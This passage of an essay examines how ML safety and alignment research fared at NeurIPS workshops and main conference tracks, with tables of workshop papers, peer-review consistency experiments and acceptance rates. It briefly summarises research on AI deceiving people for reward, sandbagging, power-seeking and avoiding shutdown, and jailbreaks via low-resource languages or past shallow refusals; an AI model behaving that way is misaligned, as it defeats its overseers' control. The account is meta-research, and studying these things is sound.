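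Paul de Font-Reaulx's *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* (2022) is the clearest case, and its abstract is the only one that mentions existential risk. Most learning systems have a fixed aim set from outside, and de Font-Reaulx observed that alignment researchers had assumed the same of any AGI that could threaten humanity. On that assumption, alignment means finding the right aims before letting the system act. But an agent's basic aims can change during its lifetime. A child may take up the piano to please a parent and end up caring about music for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx argued that the task for designers of such a system is to build a higher-level function that steers its changing aims towards a stable state in which the system behaves in accordance with human values.

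He concluded that there is a substantial probability that AGI will have such changing aims, and proposed a research agenda for that case. If he is right, checking a system's aims before deployment would not be enough. But nobody can yet test the claim, and the abstract reports no experiment or proof, so a reviewer would have to judge the argument as philosophy.

*Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target* (Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes, 2022) reports a survey of roughly 1,000 workers in the United States about moral questions and ways society could settle moral disagreements. Alignment researchers have long faced the question of whose values an AI system should follow if people disagree. One possible answer is that it should follow a procedure for reaching decisions rather than any individual's current beliefs.

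As expected, the respondents disagreed strongly on questions such as whether abortion is immoral. Many also said they would keep their view even if they changed their mind about a fact that seems relevant, such as whether the foetus is conscious. Yet they generally approved of letting society decide through democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts, or long reflection. They still approved when the researchers told them to assume that the procedure would reach the opposite view to their own.

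The researchers then ran a second survey to look for conditions that would undermine this finding. Support weakened when, for example, the people making the decision held moral or political beliefs opposed to the respondent's. This matters because a procedure would have to work among people who disagree in this way. People also find it easier to approve of a procedure in a questionnaire than to accept its verdict. The survey therefore gives some support to aligning AI with a procedure, but it doesn't show that the losing side would accept the result.

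*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, by Zhang and Wischik (2022), treats a conventional subject, the detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) data, in an unusual form, as a list of false beliefs that researchers held about one intuitive method. The method is to fit a model that estimates how densely the training examples are packed around any point, and to flag inputs in sparse regions. Researchers had already found that this fails with deep learning, where a model may assign high density to data unlike its training data. Zhang and Wischik also discussed a popular alternative based on likelihood ratios, which compare how probable an input is under two models instead of relying on density under one.

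Andi Zhang also co-authored another poster at the workshop. *OOD Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (Mingtian Zhang and colleagues, 2022) put several ratio-based detectors into a common mathematical framework, proposed a new one and reported competitive benchmark results. It is much closer to an ordinary main-track paper than the first poster, which listed misconceptions about the same problem, although a reader who wants to know why detectors fail might learn more from that list.

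*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 industry practitioners about how they manage the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and their first reactions to two techniques from safety engineering. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace the consequences. In System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they start from how people and machines control one another and look for actions that could be unsafe even if no part is broken.

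Rismani and colleagues found that the two techniques could give risk assessment the structure it lacked, but that they would be hard to fit into the fast pace of the machine learning industry. They called on researchers to strengthen such frameworks and test whether they work. Testing is important because the interviews recorded what practitioners thought of the techniques, not whether using them prevented any harm.

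In one of the first forty papers, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2022), a partly overlapping team, applied STPA to the databases that many US states use to monitor prescription drugs. Several of these databases rely on a risk score derived from machine learning. The team looked for social and ethical risks and for concrete design changes to reduce them. STPA suits this case because an accurate score can still cause harm, which researchers who study only its accuracy would miss. For example, a pharmacist might treat a high score as an instruction to refuse a patient when its designers meant it as a prompt to ask questions.

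Negative results are a less clear case, since a main track can publish them and NeurIPS now gives them their own label, but the workshop took several. *Certified defences hurt generalisation* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2022) found that image classifiers with a mathematical guarantee against certain attacks were less accurate, less robust and less fair than classifiers hardened by trial and error. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems. They showed people arguments for a right and a wrong answer to hard reading comprehension questions, followed by a round of counter-arguments. The readers performed about as well with the arguments as without them. The test covered one kind of question and two rounds, so it does not refute debate in general, but researchers who might build on the idea need to know about the result.

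### SoLaR and its sociotechnical papers

The first SoLaR workshop, in 2023, had at least 58 posters. The next table shows the first 52 in the programme NeurIPS published, classified by the same rules, and repeats the totals for the ML Safety workshop. Policy proposals count as conceptual arguments.

| Kind of contribution | ML Safety 2022, first 40 | SoLaR 2023, first 52 |
|---|---|---|
| New method or attack | 23 (58%) | 27 (52%) |
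| Theory | 7 (18%) | 1 (2%) |
| Benchmark or evaluation | 6 (15%) | 15 (29%) |
| Conceptual argument or policy proposal | 2 (5%) | 8 (15%) |
| Negative result | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) |
| Human survey | 1 (3%) | 0 |

New methods and attacks made up more than half of each sample. Theory almost disappeared at SoLaR, and the share of evaluations nearly doubled. The workshop's focus on language models probably explains much of this, because by late 2023 researchers could query a commercial model without building anything, and several of the SoLaR papers did so. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), for example, translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and found that GPT-4 gave usable answers 79 per cent of the time. The organisers gave this paper the best-paper talk. The paper also suited their aim of joining safety with fairness, because it identified the neglect of people who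 speak less common languages as the source of a security flaw that affects all users.

The negative result came from Dorner, Sühr and colleagues (2023), who gave language models personality tests designed for people. The models often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Dorner and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot interpret the models' scores as they would a person's.

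The eight conceptual and policy papers show what sociotechnical work meant in practice. Ezell and Loeb (2023) argued that the United States should supplement its industry-specific rules with oversight of general-purpose language models after release, perhaps through a new agency. A single model can cause related harms in medicine, finance and education, and a regulator responsible for one industry sees only some of them. They looked to other federal agencies for precedents. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) proposed an international consortium of AI developers and independent evaluators. They worried that there were too few kinds of evaluator, that evaluators allocated their effort poorly, and that competition could lower standards.

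Desai, Jacobs and Card (2023) drew on archival studies. They compared the text collections that developers use to train language models to archives, and the automatic filtering of those collections to appraisal, the process by which archivists decide what to keep. On this view, filtering out "low-quality" text is a judgement about whose writing is worth preserving. They argued that such choices matter even apart from their effect on a model, because the datasets exist in their own right and influence later research.

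The organisers picked 15 of the 52 posters as spotlights, including two of the eight papers of argument or policy. These two were the paper on archives and one by Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) on the hazards of making downloadable models easier to modify. That is 25 per cent of the eight, compared with 30 per cent of the other 44, but the numbers are too small to show a preference either way.

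The 2024 programme, also from NeurIPS, lists 71 papers by title and author. Judging by their titles, at least eight make arguments about law, policy or philosophy. Two concern liability for the actions of AI agents, and others concern the international sharing of AI's benefits, standards for evaluation, and control over who gets access to models. Francis Ward contributed *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, two years after contributing other conceptual work, on the definition of deception, to the ML Safety workshop.

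Eight other titles from 2024 mention bias, fairness or stereotypes. Three concern either sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, or how to draw out a model's full abilities. Specialists in discrimination and in deceptive AI thus shared a poster session, as the organisers had hoped.

### What the workshops added

Judging by these programmes, the workshops did little to widen the subjects that machine learning researchers could present. Most of the accepted papers were methods, proofs or evaluations of kinds that main tracks already published. But the workshops also gave other forms of work reviewers and an audience at a machine learning conference, including a survey of moral attitudes, interviews with engineers, a proposal for a regulator and an untested argument about AGI. Such papers made up only about 8 per cent of the ML Safety posters, at the lowest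 count, and 15 per cent of the SoLaR sample. Few technical researchers would have come across them in law or philosophy journals.

The list of accepted papers does not show whether these papers went to a workshop because main tracks had rejected them, since it does not record earlier submissions. Some SoLaR papers may even have been under review at a main track at the same time. The list also leaves out the papers that the workshop rejected, so it does not show whether unconventional work had a better chance there than elsewhere.

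SoLaR's 2024 call gave examples of the work it wanted. Its examples on safety and alignment included *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, from the NeurIPS 2022 proceedings, so at least one main track had already accepted work on reward hacking. The governance examples included a paper on independent audits of AI from the 2022 AIES conference, and the philosophy examples included an article on values and alignment from the journal *Minds and Machines*. Sociotechnical work therefore had archival venues of its own. For a policy paper presented at SoLaR and never submitted to the NeurIPS main track, the most likely alternative to the workshop may have been a law review or an ethics conference.

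## Did main tracks turn safety research away?

Safety researchers needed a substitute for the main track only if it would not take their work, and some say it wouldn't. There is little evidence for the complaint that reviewers dislike the subject. The complaint that they dislike papers that argue about future systems without a proof or an experiment is more convincing, at least for the years before conferences opened tracks for position papers.

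### What researchers complained about

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) argued that AGI trained like today's most capable models could learn to deceive people to receive higher reward. ICML had rejected the paper the year before. Richard Ngo complained publicly that although ICML allowed position papers, it had found the paper's key concerns too "speculative" and called it "unpublishable" without more "objectively established technical work". A forum thread mocking him, *Richard Ngo submits rationalist mythology as ICML conference paper*, quotes his complaint, which gives only his side of a confidential review. The reviewers reportedly liked the paper, but a chair overruled them.

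If Ngo's account is right, ICML objected to the form of the argument more than to its subject. The objection has some merit, because nobody can test a claim about a system that does not exist yet. But a position paper is an argument by definition, so requiring established technical results in effect excludes position papers.

NeurIPS once gave its reviewers a reason to mark such papers down. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) summarises the reviewer instructions from 2014, when Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence chaired the conference's programme. Reviewers had to judge quality partly by whether a submission was complete or "merely a position paper", and significance partly by whether it would "advance the state of the art in a demonstrable way". A new adversarial patch that hides objects from a detector better than the last one meets the significance test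 with a single number, but De Font-Reaulx's argument about an AGI whose aims change, from the 2022 ML Safety workshop, could not have met it.

The same instructions also gave unusual work a chance. Reviewers could credit a paper for a "unique theoretical or pragmatic approach", and they gave a separate impact score to papers that differed from typical submissions. The instructions allowed a high impact score even for a paper with too little evaluation, if it could open a new direction. However, reviewers often disagreed about which papers these were, so the outcome for an unconventional paper depended even more on who reviewed it. When two groups of reviewers judged the same papers, their impact scores had a correlation of only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their quality scores (1 would mean perfect agreement).

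Seb Farquhar, a safety researcher, gave four reasons in an online comment why alignment researchers tend not to submit to peer-reviewed venues:

- The venues are slow, and a wait of about four months counts as good.
- They have few reviewers who are experts in alignment, so the reviews are poor and complain about distractions.
- Reviewers often put in little effort.
- Many alignment researchers have never learned to write papers that machine learning conferences accept, and bad experiences put them off.

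Only the shortage of expert reviewers is specific to alignment. Slow and careless reviewing affects every subject, and researchers can learn to write in the expected style. Farquhar was also explaining why people don't submit to main tracks, not why main tracks reject papers. But an author who expects a poor review after four months may reasonably prefer a workshop that gives a decision in one, and conference rejection figures don't include papers withheld for that reason.

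The founders of a planned journal called Alignment have made a similar case. In *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon*, they wrote that journals and machine learning conferences serve some parts of alignment research but leave "significant gaps". In *An Alignment Journal Features and Policies*, they promised to emphasise scientific and conceptual understanding and give less weight to "empirical hill climbing", which means raising benchmark scores by repeated small improvements. This implies they think existing venues reward such work too much, though the founders have a reason to stress the faults of their competitors.

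Conferences had no formal place for some kinds of paper, whatever their subject. *Position* (2025) proposed a "Refutations and Critiques" track where researchers could publish critical re-examinations of earlier conference papers, including their own. Zhang and Wischik's list of false beliefs about out-of-distribution detection, from the 2022 workshop, might have suited such a track. But the proposal covered all of machine learning, and a critique of a new training method would also have lacked a dedicated track.

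It is also unclear whether the safety community would review papers better. *Review AI Alignment Posts* is a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. One participant predicted, without much confidence, that reviews by the forum's users would be bad at engaging with details, partly because typical commenters don't know enough machine learning to judge them. Reviewers who can't check an experiment will reject good papers and accept bad ones, as will reviewers who are unfamiliar with alignment.

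### Safety papers at NeurIPS 2021

Main tracks accepted many safety papers while researchers were making these complaints. The third issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, billed as a roundup of safety papers from NeurIPS, has 11 entries on robustness, 10 on monitoring and 7 on alignment. It is unclear how many of these were accepted at NeurIPS, because the issue also covers work from elsewhere and does not give each paper's venue.

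*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, from the NeurIPS 2021 main track, is typical of the robustness papers. Earlier researchers had claimed that transformers, a newer kind of network, resist adversarial attacks better than convolutional networks (CNNs), the older standard for images. The paper's more careful comparison showed that transformers did handle unfamiliar data better. But their advantage against adversarial attacks came from one component, a smooth activation function, and a CNN with the same component was about as robust. Reviewers could judge this controlled experiment on a familiar question without having any view on the future of AI.

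NeurIPS also accepted alignment work, including a benchmark for preference-based learning in its separate track for datasets and benchmarks. In preference-based learning, a teacher compares an agent's behaviours instead of writing down a reward. The researchers simulated teachers with human failings, such as skipping questions, making random mistakes, or giving too much weight to how an attempt ended. Other researchers could then test, without recruiting human teachers, whether their methods could learn from imperfect people, as real systems would have to.

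*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the most telling example. It proved that in many environments, most possible rewards would lead an ideal agent to keep its options open, for instance by avoiding shutdown. The newsletter described this as a failure mode that will become more concerning as AI advances. ICML called Ngo and his co-authors' concerns about much the same behaviour speculative, but NeurIPS accepted Turner and colleagues' paper in its main track, where reviewers could check the proofs.

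This suggests that researchers could get papers about existential concerns into main tracks by turning those concerns into theorems or experiments. It doesn't show how often main tracks accepted conceptual work. The newsletter covers empirical research and aims to suit the wider machine learning community, so it would probably have left out most philosophical papers even if NeurIPS had accepted them.

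### One paper, two committees

To judge whether reviewers rejected a safety paper out of prejudice against its subject, we need to know how often they reject papers for no consistent reason. NeurIPS has measured this twice by having two committees judge the same papers.

In the first experiment, in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence chose about 10 per cent of the 1,678 submissions for review by two committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random and the area chairs by hand, so that each committee had the necessary expertise. Authors knew their papers were part of the experiment because they had to answer two sets of reviews. NeurIPS accepted a paper if either committee wanted it.

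Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a larger version of the experiment from 2021, when submissions had reached 9,122. They again duplicated 10 per cent of papers, but this time they kept the experiment secret from the committees and disguised the copies with the identification numbers of withdrawn submissions. If only one committee wanted to accept a paper, it got in unless the other had found a fatal flaw.

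| | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers with a split decision | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected share if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

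The committees did only a little better than chance. Each would have rejected about half the papers the other accepted. The 2014 figure is imprecise because it is based on so few acceptances, but the 2021 experiment was five times larger and gave almost the same result. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that reviewing had become noisier as NeurIPS grew.

Much of the disagreement concerned borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted as agreements the decisions that area chairs had marked as close calls, the share of split decisions fell from 23 to 16 per cent. But for 24 papers, all the members of one committee agreed to accept and all the members of the other agreed to reject.

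Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to differences of opinion between reviewers. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gave paper *i* as a sum of three parts:

*score(i, j) = f(i) + b(j) + e(i, j)*

Here *f(i)* is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, *b(j)* is how generous the reviewer is in general, and *e(i, j)* is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The estimated variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After correcting for generosity, personal opinion therefore accounts for 1.27 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about half, of the variation in scores. In a simulation with this much subjectivity and three reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted a little over 60 per cent of the papers the first had accepted.

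Reviewers for other conferences disagree too. *Learning representations of learning representations* (González-Márquez and Kobak, 2024) found a correlation of 0.40 between the scores that two ICLR reviewers gave the same paper, and cited correlations of 0.16 and 0.25 for two computational neuroscience conferences. However, ICLR reviewers can change their scores after discussing the paper, which probably raises their agreement.

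### How much does a rejection show?

When two committees judged the same papers in 2021, a paper that one committee rejected had a 14.9 per cent chance of acceptance by the other, while a paper that one accepted had about a 49 per cent chance. A rejection is therefore some evidence that a paper is weak, but it is very poor evidence of prejudice against the paper's subject, because the committees disagreed so often.

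A few rejections in a row are weak evidence that a main track is biased against safety papers. Suppose the track accepts a quarter of all submissions and treats safety like any other subject. A researcher who submits four safety papers of average quality has about a 32 per cent chance of four rejections (0.75⁴). If dozens of researchers do the same, several will have all their papers rejected, and they are the ones most likely to write about it. Showing reliably that safety papers had a 15 per cent chance of acceptance instead of 25 would require the outcomes of roughly 130 submissions, including those whose authors never complained.

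Authors also tend to overestimate their chances of acceptance. In a survey that accompanied the 2021 experiment, the median author predicted a 70 per cent chance, but the true rate was about 26 per cent. Most rejections therefore surprise at least one author. Authors who work on an unusual subject can easily blame the subject for a rejection, but they may be wrong.

Papers can also be rejected unfairly for reasons other than their subject. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (2020) reported strong bias for or against institutions in ICLR decisions from 2017 to 2020, after controlling for a paper's quality. It also reported lower scores and acceptance rates for women. If safety researchers were more likely to work at small non-profits than at famous universities, institutional bias might have lowered their acceptance rate, which would then look like the result of prejudice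 against safety research.

But noise in reviewing does not rule out prejudice. If nearly all reviewers thought arguments about AGI were science fiction, two committees drawn from them would both reject such papers, and this would count as agreement in the experiment. The 462 papers that both committees rejected in 2021 could include any number of good papers on an unpopular subject. Neither experiment's results were broken down by subject, so we cannot tell how many.

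Cortes and Lawrence saw an advantage in disagreement between committees. They argued that if committees are going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that no type of paper is always wrongly rejected. An author with an unfashionable paper can try again and may find more sympathetic reviewers. This happened to Ngo and colleagues, whose work entered ICLR's main proceedings in 2024, still described as a position paper. The paper may have improved between the two decisions, so the comparison is not clean, but it does show that one main track published the kind of argument that another had reportedly rejected as unpublishable.

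### Acceptance rates by subject

Comparing acceptance rates between subjects is the direct way to look for prejudice, but it requires a list of rejected papers. No public list exists for NeurIPS or ICML before 2023. In 2021, NeurIPS kept the reviews of rejected papers private unless the authors chose to release them. ICLR, by contrast, has shown all submissions on OpenReview since 2017.

González-Márquez and Kobak collected 24,445 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024 and used the authors' keywords to sort 53.4 per cent of them into 45 subjects. Adversarial machine learning was the second-largest subject, with 870 papers, after reinforcement learning, with 1,266. There were also 275 papers on out-of-distribution data, 177 on interpretability and 175 on robustness more generally. So ICLR received many papers on problems that the safety workshops also covered.

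González-Márquez and Kobak then used a language model to place every abstract on a map, with similar papers close together, and coloured the map by decision. If reviewers had been hostile to a subject, its part of the map should have shown unusually many rejections. They saw no systematic differences between subfields and concluded that ICLR's decisions did not seem biased towards certain topics.

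This is good evidence that ICLR did not shut out robustness research. It is weaker evidence for alignment, because none of the 45 subjects is alignment or safety. The researchers began with the 200 most common keywords and dropped any subject with fewer than 50 papers, so alignment and safety keywords were probably too rare to qualify. ICLR could have rejected a few dozen papers making arguments about AGI without a visible pattern on a map of 24,000 papers. The map also leaves out work that researchers never submitted because they expected rejection.

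By 2025, authors submitting to any of the three main conferences could choose a primary area that included safety. The primary area is a subject label that helps the conference assign reviewers. NeurIPS puts safety under the social and economic aspects of machine learning, together with fairness, interpretability and privacy. ICLR has an area called "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". ICML lists safety as a subdivision of its area for social aspects. These labels should reduce the shortage of expert reviewers that Farquhar described, but only if enough specialists volunteer to review.

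Of the 29 accepted ICML 2026 papers with the lowest submission numbers, two, or 7 per cent, have ICML's safety label. With so small a sample, safety's true share of accepted papers could be anywhere from about 2 to 22 per cent. The share also doesn't show whether reviewers favoured or disfavoured safety, because that depends on how many safety papers were submitted. If safety made up 4 per cent of submissions, a 7 per cent share of acceptances would mean that safety papers were accepted at a higher rate than other papers, but if it made up 12 per cent, their rate would be lower.

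The label is also an imperfect guide to a paper's subject. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* the keyword "AI Safety" but submitted it under large language models. ICML accepted it as a spotlight, a distinction for better papers. Of the two papers labelled as safety, one is about inputs that make language models state falsehoods and the other is about detecting AI-generated images. Both are useful, but a reader looking for research on keeping control of advanced AI would learn more from *Reward-free Alignment*. ICLR's area is broader still, and its 2026 submissions include an attack on image compression.

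ICLR is the best place to compare safety with other subjects because its submissions are public. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports that the conference accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4 per cent. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, many presumably after seeing low scores. Excluding withdrawn papers and those rejected on procedural grounds raises the acceptance rate to about 39 per cent. An acceptance rate for safety papers must therefore treat withdrawals in the same way as the overall rate it is compared with, or safety could falsely appear to do much better or worse than average.

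A comparison of acceptance rates must also stay within one year. ICLR's overall rate fell from 32 per cent in 2025, according to the conference's fact sheet (ICLR, 2026), so papers on any subject were more likely to be rejected in 2026. Without acceptance rates for safety papers, we can't say whether they now do better or worse than others at ICLR. But conferences regularly accept them in their main tracks and ask authors to identify them as such.

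### Position papers and prizes

The most important change for conceptual work was the introduction of position-paper tracks. ICML opened one in 2024, the year after it rejected a paper by Ngo and his co-authors, and publishes the accepted papers in its proceedings. NeurIPS followed in 2025. Reviewers for these tracks cannot fairly dismiss a submission for being a position paper. They judge whether its argument is sound and worth discussing, which suits a paper on AI governance or the risks of AGI much better than comparing its results with the state of the art.

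Reviewers can still reject a position paper as too speculative, and position paper tracks also have to deal with AI-generated submissions. In a post about such submissions to its 2026 track, NeurIPS said that people must write most of the final text themselves, may use AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes, and must declare how they used it. Language models can produce a plausible essay far more easily than a new proof or a careful experiment, so reviewers may become more suspicious of papers that consist only of argument. That suspicion would also hurt honest researchers who write conceptual safety papers.

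Safety papers have won main-track awards. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* won a best paper award at ICML in 2018. In it, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several published defences against adversarial attacks. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* won an outstanding paper award at ICLR in 2025. Qi and colleagues showed that safety training often affects little more than the first few words of a model's answer, so an attacker who gets past the initial refusal can often obtain the rest of a harmful answer.

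Another of ICML's best papers, from 2024, continued a line of research that had also appeared at the ML Safety workshop. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues reported there in 2022 that arguments for and against an answer did not help people with hard reading questions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models argue rather than people. Human judges who read the debates were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a simple baseline. ICML's main track thus gave one of its highest honours to a method meant for supervising AI systems more capable than humans.

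Awards are a poor guide to an ordinary paper's chances, though. A committee picks a handful of winners from thousands of papers, and these choices vary even more between committees than acceptance decisions do. In the 2021 experiment, one committee chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only three. All three prize-winning papers also report experiments, so they do not show that reviewers had become more receptive to conceptual work.

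### Other archival venues

Authors whose papers were rejected by NeurIPS had options other than workshops. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found that 427, about a third, had appeared in other venues, including 72 at AAAI, 33 at ICML, and 15 at later NeurIPS conferences. These papers covered all subjects, and a conceptual paper on alignment would have had fewer possible venues at the time.

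Since then, safety researchers have gained several archival options. AAAI, a large conference that had hosted the SafeAI workshops since 2019, ran a special track on AI alignment in 2025. Alignment papers that AAAI would once have considered alongside work on planning or computer vision could now go to reviewers who had volunteered to judge alignment research.

The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) first met in February 2023. It covers attacks, defences, privacy and fairness, much as the security workshops before it did, and it publishes formal proceedings. Besides ordinary research, it accepts position papers and papers that organise existing knowledge. A careful account of why a family of defences keeps failing would fit there even if it offered no better defence.

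COLM, the conference that hosted SoLaR in 2025, first met in October 2024. It covers language models, including their safety and their effects on society. By late 2024 most safety researchers were studying language models, so a paper on jailbreaking or on training models from human preferences fit its scope.

These venues are younger than the three main conferences, and an author who wants the widest audience or a well-known venue on their CV may still prefer NeurIPS. Access to the main conferences is also getting harder in one respect, as ICLR limits every author to 20 submissions and new authors to one for its 2027 conference. Few people write more than 20 papers a year, but the limit of one could matter to someone who comes to safety from another field with two finished papers. Because reviewing is so noisy, a second submission gives an author another chance of acceptance, and newcomers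 will have to send theirs to another conference or a workshop.

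## How many workshop papers reached a main track, and how?

Nobody appears to have measured how often machine learning workshop papers later reach a conference. The closest published figures are for conference papers that were later extended or republished in journals. *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* (2018) cites a survey of 200 conference papers that found a share of about 26 per cent, and a study of computer vision that found 30 per cent. Researchers have more reason to republish a non-archival workshop paper than a conference paper, because the workshop paper is not yet a formal publication.

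Cortes and Lawrence's search for papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 shows how much such a rate depends on which papers researchers can find. They found 680 of the 1,264 papers. Of these, 427 had appeared in other venues, 177 were only on arXiv (a website where researchers post papers without peer review), and 76 had no venue attached. The 427 were 34 per cent of all the rejected papers but 63 per cent of those found. The lower figure is a minimum, since some of the missing papers may have appeared under new titles. The higher one is probably too high, because published papers are easier to find than abandoned ones.

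A workshop's publication rules also affect how many of its papers later reach a main track. *workshops and mini conferences* (2016), a post on a language technology blog, warns that a workshop with formal proceedings will attract many papers whose authors have given up on the main conference. Nearly all NeurIPS workshops are non-archival, so authors don't need to hold back their best work for a main conference.

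Length can also affect whether a workshop paper is eligible for a main track. NeurIPS advises workshop organisers to consider allowing submissions of four pages or fewer, because some computer vision conferences treat longer peer-reviewed workshop papers as prior publications. A six-page workshop paper might therefore be ineligible for one of those conferences, even though NeurIPS regards it as unpublished.

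### Twenty papers from the 2022 workshop

The 2022 ML Safety workshop took place long enough ago for most full versions to have appeared. The table below tracks the first twenty posters in the programme NeurIPS published. A later paper counts as a version of the workshop paper if it shares authors and a central method or result. "Main track" means the main track of NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, and "other archival" includes the main tracks of other conferences.

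| Workshop paper | Outcome | Later venue, with the new title if it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization | None known | |
| Measuring Robustness with Black-Box Adversarial Attack using Reinforcement Learning | Unclear | A related three-page paper, AAAI 2024 |
| Investigating causal understanding in LLMs | None known | |
| Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target | None known | |
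| Interpolating Compressed Parameter Subspaces | None known | |
| Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning | Main track | NeurIPS 2023, *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* |
| Multiple Remote Adversarial Patches | None known | |
| Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning | Other archival | AAAI 2023 |
| Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter | None known | |
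| Tracking the Risk of Machine Learning Systems with Partial Monitoring | Main track | ICML 2024, *Randomized Confidence Bounds for Stochastic Partial Monitoring* |
| The Reward Hypothesis is False | Other archival | UAI 2023, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* |
| Training Time Adversarial Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning | Other archival | ICIP 2023, *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* |
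| Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency | None known | |
| CUDA: Curriculum of Data Augmentation for Long-tailed Recognition | Main track | ICLR 2023 |
| Certified defences hurt generalisation | None known | |
| Discovering Bugs in Vision Models | None known | |
| Context-Adaptive Deep Neural Networks via Bridge-Mode Connectivity | None known | |
| Constraining Low-level Representations to Define Effective Confidence Scores | Main track | ICLR 2023, *Constraining Representations Yields Models That Know What They Don't Know* |
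| On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations | Main track | ICLR 2023 |
| Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models | Other archival | CVPR 2023 |

Nine of the twenty workshop papers have a known archival version. Five reached the main track of one of the three best-known conferences. The other four went to AAAI, UAI (the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence), CVPR (the leading computer vision conference) and ICIP (a conference on image processing).

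Because the sample has only twenty papers, sampling error alone means the true rate for the whole workshop could be anywhere from about 26 to 66 per cent. The twenty were also the first papers in the programme, which has more work on attacks further down.

The ten entries marked "none known" are the least certain. They don't rest on a complete search of every conference and journal, so some of these papers may have been published, possibly under new titles. Five of the nine papers with an archival version have a new title, and three of those titles keep hardly a word of the original. *Tracking the Risk of Machine Learning Systems* became *Randomized Confidence Bounds*, which a search of proceedings for the original title would not find. At least nine papers therefore have later versions, and the true number may well be higher.

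It can also be hard to decide whether two papers are versions of the same work. The second paper in the table, from 2022, describes an attack in which a reinforcement learning agent adds as little noise as possible to an image to make a classifier mislabel it. The reference list of *Robustness and Visual Explanation* (2024) includes several close successors by much the same team, such as *Robustness with query-efficient adversarial attack using reinforcement learning*. *Robustness and Visual Explanation* itself extends the approach to video and heart signals, and is three pages long in the AAAI proceedings. Yet *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) still cites the 2022 paper as a workshop paper. The idea has clearly reached archival venues, but whether the paper counts as having done so depends on how much of its content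 a later version must keep.

The first paper, by Alex Turner and his co-authors, is about how an AI system can avoid unwanted side effects when its instructions only roughly match what its designer wants. They modelled this as a game in which the system learns its true objective only later, and proved that the best policy balances the system's current reward against its ability to do a range of future tasks.

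*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) was on arXiv by June, three months before the workshop deadline. That month it also appeared as the third chapter of Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). If no conference published it, the workshop was its final venue. But Turner had already used the work for his doctorate and needed another publication less than most students do.

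All nine papers that moved to a main track present a method, an attack or a proof. They include two of the alignment papers, both mathematical works by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate. One proves limits on what reward functions can express. The other concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. Researchers usually assume a simple model of human behaviour for this, such as that people nearly always choose the best option. Skalse and Abate worked out how far real behaviour can depart from each of three standard models before the system infers the wrong preferences.

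The survey of moral attitudes by Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes has no known archival version, but neither do several ordinary experimental papers in the table. This single case is therefore only weak evidence that unconventional papers are less likely to get one.

### The calendar

ICLR 2023 required full papers by 28 September 2022. The workshop's deadline was two days later, on 30 September, according to the ML Safety Newsletter. For much of the 2022 programme, these dates do not support crediting workshop comments with improving a paper that later appeared at ICLR.

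| Date | Event | Papers from the table |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2022 | AAAI 2023 deadline | Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning |
| 28 September | ICLR 2023 deadline | CUDA; Constraining Low-level Representations; Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning |
| 30 September | ML Safety workshop deadline | All twenty |
| 5–18 November | ICLR authors answer reviews and revise | The three ICLR papers |
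| 11 November | CVPR 2023 deadline | Improving Zero-shot Generalization |
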